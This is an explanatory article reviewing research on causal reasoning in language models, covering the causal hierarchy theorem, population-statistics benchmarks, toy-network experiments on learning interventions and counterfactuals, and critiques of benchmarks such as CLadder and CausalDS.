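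The theorem therefore applies to a language model discovering causal facts from raw data, not to one recalling published causal facts or reasoning from stated causal assumptions. A model that has only the hospital's records, like a human statistician with the same records, needs further assumptions or a trial to establish whether the drug helps on average. Without these, it could still give the right answer, but the records would not show that it was right.

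### Do language models know layer 1?

Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) argue in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* that language models lack even layer 1 knowledge of the real world, and that their answers at layers 2 and 3 are unreliable for that reason. The usual argument grants that the models have layer 1 knowledge and denies that they can get any higher. Bareinboim, who co-authored the theorem, also worked on this paper.

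They built a benchmark of 169 tasks from ten datasets on the US population, covering subjects such as income, health, drug use, household finances and arrests. In 75 of the tasks, the model must give the distribution of one characteristic given one other, such as whether people of a certain age have ever used marijuana. The other 94 involve yes-or-no outcomes conditional on two to five characteristics.

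The researchers elicited the model's distribution in two ways. They could ask "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?" and measure how much probability the model gave to "yes" and "no". Or they could ask outright for the probability that a 16-year-old has used it. A score of 0 means that the model did no better than a crude guess, such as treating all answers as equally likely. A score of 100 means that its distribution was statistically indistinguishable from the real one. The best average scores were low:

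| | Given one characteristic | Given two to five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking the question itself | 22 | 17 |
| Asking for the probability | 41 | 33 |

On 63 of the harder tasks, the team also tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which newer models have since replaced. Both did better than the open models but still scored poorly. A method that gives the overall average for every group of people scores 46. If the team had used that method as the zero point, every model's score would have been close to zero. On the 11 tasks where the team tried web search, GPT-4.1 scored zero both with and without it.

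Asking for the probability roughly doubled the scores, but they are low either way. This is not very surprising, because text about people is not a random sample of people. For example, people don't write an article about each teenager who has not tried marijuana. Text can therefore be a poor source of layer 1 facts about a population and still contain many layer 2 facts from published trials, which the usual argument does not account for.

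To draw conclusions about the higher layers from these scores, Plečko and colleagues add to their statement of the causal hierarchy theorem that causal assumptions without the observational distribution do not determine the answers at layers 2 and 3 either. They infer that if a model's distribution differs from the true one, its answers about interventions or counterfactuals are not guaranteed to be correct.

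The 2020 theorem is only about drawing higher-layer conclusions from lower-layer data. The additional claim is separate, though it is sound for the intended assumptions, which are causal diagrams and "ignorability" statements (statements that treatment is as good as random within certain groups). In the drug example, for instance, adjustment needed the hospital's figures as well as the diagram.

Someone who reads in a trial report the survival rates with and without the drug knows its average effect without knowing how many patients have the symptom or how often doctors prescribe the drug. Some causal questions can be answered without numbers. A diagram in which chocolate does not affect laureates is enough to conclude that making people eat chocolate would not change how many laureates a country has, whatever the share of countries with many laureates.

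An answer without a guarantee can also be close to the truth. Suppose a model has the right diagram for the drug example but uses 30% as the share of patients with the symptom, when the true share is 23.75%. If its other figures are right, adjustment gives a survival rate of 31% with the drug and 42% without it. The estimated drop in survival is then 11 percentage points instead of the true 15, which still correctly shows that the drug does harm on average.

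The benchmark matters most where people rely on a model's memory for population figures. Plečko and colleagues give the example of a tired 45-year-old woman who tells a chatbot her weight and smoking habits and asks how likely she is to have diabetes. They also question methods that use language models' predictions to improve estimates of causal effects. In both cases the answer directly uses layer 1 figures, and a correct causal diagram would not fix an error in them.

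## What have models been shown to learn about causes from passive training?

The theorem doesn't settle whether a model that learns causal facts from text can do more than repeat them. The "causal parrot" conjecture is that it can't. This is hard to test in ordinary language models because nobody knows everything in their training data. Researchers have therefore built small artificial systems, chosen exactly what the training data contains, and tested networks on systems or questions left out of it.

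### Learning to experiment by imitation

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, asked whether someone could learn to be a scientist just by reading about past experiments. They trained a neural network to imitate an expert program. In each episode, the expert faced a new system of five variables, A to E. It first set each variable in turn to 4 or −4 and recorded how the others responded. It then received the goal of making one variable as large as possible, and took the best action given what it had found. During training, the network only learned to predict the expert's next action from the records and never acted itself.

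The researchers left out of training every system in which D affects E, directly or through other variables, though D and E could still correlate because of a common cause. They then had the network try to maximise E in new systems where D was the main influence on E. It experimented as the expert had, found the link and came close to the highest possible reward. Simple shortcuts don't explain this well, because the network matched the optimal choice more often than it matched any of the four shortcuts the researchers tested, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value of E or acting on the variable most correlated with E.

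This is consistent with the theorem for two reasons. The training records described interventions, so they were layer 2 data even though the network received them passively. The network also did not have to infer the new systems' behaviour from those records, because it had learned how to experiment and its own five interventions supplied layer 2 data about them. In a further test, the researchers replaced the experiments with observation alone, both in training and afterwards. The network then did much worse, though still better than with no data at all.

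The procedure carried over to new systems only when training was varied enough. The original training set allowed 1,277 different causal diagrams. With 428 diagrams, the network did worse on the new systems, and with 195 it did badly and showed signs of overfitting. The systems were also small, and the expert's demonstrations were near-perfect and unlimited in number.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and no training beyond predicting text. They gave it a game with three objects, in which a player wins by choosing the object that is unique in colour, shape or texture, but doesn't know which of these features counts. The player can first experiment by changing one object's colour, shape or texture and seeing whether choosing it brings a reward. The prompt contained four complete games, in which only two of the three features ever counted.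 Chinchilla then played a game in which the third feature counted. It failed if the examples included neither explanations of each result nor step-by-step reasoning. It succeeded if they included either one, and did so most reliably if they included both.

The researchers had picked the best of ten prompts, using games about the two familiar features. The examples also had to show a player testing all three features every time. If the player instead stopped experimenting after finding the answer, and texture was the missing feature, the examples never showed anyone testing texture. Chinchilla then did drastically worse. So it could handle a new result from an experiment it had seen in the examples, but had much more trouble with an experiment it had not been shown.

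### Counterfactuals about new systems

Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, trained a network of the same type as GPT on text in an invented language. The text described 59,049 SCMs, each with four variables in a fixed order. An earlier variable could push a later one up, push it down or leave it alone. Every string of text began with four letters that named a system, and there were two kinds of string:

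- Data strings stated which variables someone had set, from none to two of them, and then gave the resulting values of all four.
- Inference strings gave worked answers to counterfactual questions, such as what the variables would have been with V1 set to −2, given that V2 was in fact −0.3.

The training text therefore contained both layer 2 data and layer 3 answers. But for 1,000 of the systems, the text included only data strings. The network's counterfactual answers about these systems had an average error of 0.016, about the same as for the other systems (0.017). Always guessing the average answer would have given an average error of 2.24. The text contained no counterfactual answers about these 1,000 systems, so the network can't have memorized them. It had combined what it learned from each system's data with a method of calculation it learned from the other systems.

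Going from experiments to counterfactuals doesn't contradict the theorem here. The theorem compares the true model with every possible SCM, while all the systems here belong to one narrow family, in which effects add up, the order of the variables never changes and there are no hidden common causes. Within that family, even observational data would determine the whole model. The network could learn what the family was like from the inference strings about the other 58,049 systems, and it saw about 3,000 data strings for each system.

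Butkus and Kriegeskorte then looked for an SCM inside the network. Ten numbers, each −1, 0 or 1, define a system. They trained linear decoders to predict these numbers from a weighted sum of the network's activations (its internal values) just after the network had processed a system's name. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The decoders read one number almost perfectly from the middle of the network, but their best accuracy on each of the other nine was between 50% and 77%.

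Decoding alone doesn't show that the network uses this information. So for one system, they adjusted the activations until the decoder reported an arrow from V1 to V2 that the system did not have. The network's answers to a counterfactual question then became correct for a system with that arrow. This is good evidence that the network was using an internal model of the system, at least in this case. The edit was in the third of the network's twelve layers, where the decoder read that number correctly only 40% of the time, so it would be useful to know how often such edits work.

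### A proof about fine-tuning

Both of these networks learned from records of interventions. Inferring causes from correlations is a different task. In *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, Roy and Parbhoo (2026) argue that common training methods cannot teach it. They use the Corr2Cause benchmark, in which a model must judge whether a causal claim follows from a list of correlations and independencies among some variables.

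Their proof is about a model that scores two candidate answers to the same question. It assumes that the model uses a kernel, a fixed measure of how similar two texts are, and that its weights have a total size of at most B. If the two answers have a similarity of at least 1 − δ, where identical texts have a similarity of 1, their scores can differ by at most Bκ√(2δ), where κ is a constant. The largest possible gap is 0.2Bκ for δ = 0.02 and 0.02Bκ for δ = 0.0002. A question about d variables lists roughly d² correlations, while the competing answers, each with its reasoning, differ in only a few words. Roy and Parbhoo conclude that δ shrinks like 1/d², so the gap shrinks like 1/d.

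They apply this to three methods: supervised fine-tuning (further training on correct answers), direct preference optimisation (training on pairs of better and worse answers) and in-context learning (giving examples in the prompt). In each case, the proof holds only to the extent that the model behaves like a fixed kernel. For fine-tuning, this means the "lazy" regime, in which training barely changes how the network represents text. The proof doesn't cover pre-training.

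The proof also doesn't rely on anything specific to causes. It would apply to any long question whose candidate answers are nearly identical, and it limits the gap between two scores without determining which is higher. It doesn't address the separate problem of diagrams that fit the same observational data equally well, which no method can tell apart from that data alone. Roy and Parbhoo conflate the two problems. They describe a chain and a fork (V1 → V2 → V3 and V1 ← V2 → V3) as observationally equivalent in one place, which is correct, and as not equivalent in another. But answering a Corr2Cause question never requires choosing between such diagrams. A claim counts as true only if it holds in every diagram that fits the listed correlations, so the question always contains enough information to answer it.

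In their alternative, the language model proposes several candidate diagrams but doesn't make the final decision. A separate program picks a question whose answer differs between the diagrams, such as whether C would change if someone set A. The model answers, and the program raises the probability of the diagrams consistent with that answer. This repeats for up to 20 rounds. On Corr2Cause, the method raised the score of the language model GLM-5.1 from 34.2 to 93.2 out of 100. A smaller model fine-tuned on about 200,000 examples scored 92.0.

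On new questions with 7 to 24 variables, GLM-5.1 answered 83.2% correctly with this method and 62.4% without it. A fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, a far smaller network, averaged 52.2% and fell to 35.1% on the largest diagrams. But the correct answer to every test question is "no", so a program that always output "no" would have scored 100%.

Roy and Parbhoo call the questions interventions, but nobody sets any variable. The same language model answers them using only the same list of correlations. If two diagrams fit that list equally well, the model has no basis for predicting what an intervention would do. The proof that the method finds the right diagram assumes that the model answers correctly more than half the time. The gains on Corr2Cause may well come from breaking a hard question into easier ones. Lampinen and colleagues' agents, by contrast, got their answers from the system itself.

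### Having the evidence and using it

If passive records can include interventions, adding more of them might help a model learn about causes. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, tested this on a small GPT-style network with about 26 million parameters. The tests used Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in the data reverses once another variable is taken into account. In each test system, X raises Y, but a hidden confounder pushes them in opposite directions so strongly that they correlate negatively, much as resistance made the harmful drug look helpful. In one system, the correlation was −0.86, even though raising X by one unit raised Y by about 0.53.

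For each question, the network received four observational records from a system and had to predict Y after X was set to some value. Xun varied the share of training samples that were interventional and measured how often the network got the direction of the effect right.

| Interventional share of training | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct direction | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

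These figures seem to be based on only ten systems each, so their ups and downs mean little, but they show no steady improvement. As the share rose, the network predicted larger effects, but their direction still followed the correlation.

This failure is not very surprising, since the network had only observational records of each test system. Xun's next comparison, on 50 systems, is more informative. The networks in it were trained entirely on interventional samples and differed in the records that came with each question.

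| Records given with the question | Right direction | Little or no effect | Wrong direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observational only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Both kinds | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventional only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The network that received both observational and interventional records got most systems wrong, even though its prompts included results of interventions on X. Xun then deleted the observational records from its prompts without retraining it, and it got 7 of 9 systems right. When Xun instead kept the observational records and doubled the number of interventional ones, the network got only 4 of 8 right. So it had learned to use interventional evidence, but often failed to when observational evidence was also present. Xun's explanation is that few pairs of variables in training have a hidden common cause, so relying on the correlation works for most training questions,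 and the habit gets stronger as training continues.

The 41 out of 50 is hard to interpret because all effects in training were positive and X raised Y in every test system, so a network could do well by always predicting a positive effect. Xun found that the networks had partly learned to do this. On systems taken from another benchmark, the network given only interventional records got the direction wrong in 24 of the 27 cases where the true effect was negative. Xun then retrained the networks with positive and negative effects mixed at random. On systems like those in training, the interventional-only network now predicted effects with the right sign and, on average, 74% of their true size, while the network given both kinds of records showed almost no response. The difference between the networks therefore doesn't depend on a bias toward positive predictions, though that bias persisted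 on the other benchmark's systems.

Nobody has shown that large language models trained on ordinary text behave this way. When the experiment was run with networks of 0.93 billion parameters, mixed records still led to more reversals (14 of 44 systems, against 3 of 50), but both networks mostly predicted effects that were far too small. Still, Xun's experiments are a clear case of a network that had useful interventional evidence and did not use it. Lampinen and colleagues' network trained on 195 diagrams is a milder case, since its records contained many interventions but it learned little from them that worked on new systems.

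### Current models on causal benchmarks

CLadder, released in 2023, is one of the most widely used tests of causal reasoning in language models. It is a program that generates yes-or-no causal questions across all three layers. As *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out, each question supplies the causal diagram and the numbers needed to answer it. CLadder therefore tests whether a model can reason from stated causal assumptions, not whether it can recall causal facts or discover new ones.

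Early models did only slightly better than chance on CLadder, while current reasoning models regularly score above 90%. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, doubt that these scores show causal reasoning. They trained a random forest, a simple classifier built from many decision trees, on surface features of the questions, and it answered 87% correctly. Many questions about average effects can be answered by comparing the first two probabilities in the text and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". When the researchers removed the background and the causal diagram from the questions, the accuracy of five leading models fell by at most 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 always answered one question correctly in its original form, but almost always got it wrong when "hard" was deleted from "hard-working".

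Clarke and colleagues think the models have probably seen CLadder questions in training and learned their patterns. Removing the diagram had little effect, which is strong evidence that models can score well without using it. Clarke and colleagues also tested removing numbers needed to calculate the answer, and the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. This is weaker evidence, because a good reasoner could also make an informed guess from the remaining information. On CounterBench, a similar benchmark of counterfactual questions, the leading models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, which is about chance. The random forest trained on CLadder scored 79.1% on CounterBench, so that benchmark evidently has surface patterns too.

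Other tests generate new systems instead of filling in templates. *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) gave models a complete SCM as computer code, with up to ten variables, and asked them to predict every variable after an intervention or in a counterfactual. This again tests reasoning from stated assumptions, since the code specifies every causal relationship. GPT-5.5 was right 45% of the time when the variables had nonsense names and 61% when they were medical. After training on its own correct solutions to similar problems, a model with 3 billion parameters improved from 15% to 39% on systems with nonsense names and from 18% to 31% on medical systems, which it had not trained on.

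*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) used tasks closer to a data analyst's work. It gave twelve models a story that implies a causal diagram, a table of observational data and software for analysing it. The models had to decide whether the diagram and the data determined an effect, then estimate it if so and decline to answer if not. These tasks test both reasoning from stated assumptions and statistical skill. All twelve models recovered the diagram from the story almost perfectly. On the harder of two exams, they passed between 47% (Gemma 4 26B) and 90% (GPT-6 Astra) of the tasks marked as right or wrong. Even models that answered nearly every answerable question correctly declined only about half of the unanswerable ones.

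The most common error of this kind was to claim that the diagram determined an effect when it did not, usually in stories with an instrument, a variable that influences the outcome only through the treatment. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. How easily water soaks into the soil affects both irrigation and erosion, but nobody has measured it. The subsidy is an instrument, but it can't be used to estimate the average effect of irrigation on all fields. Fields where water can't soak in never get irrigated, whatever the subsidy, so there is no data on what irrigation would do to them.
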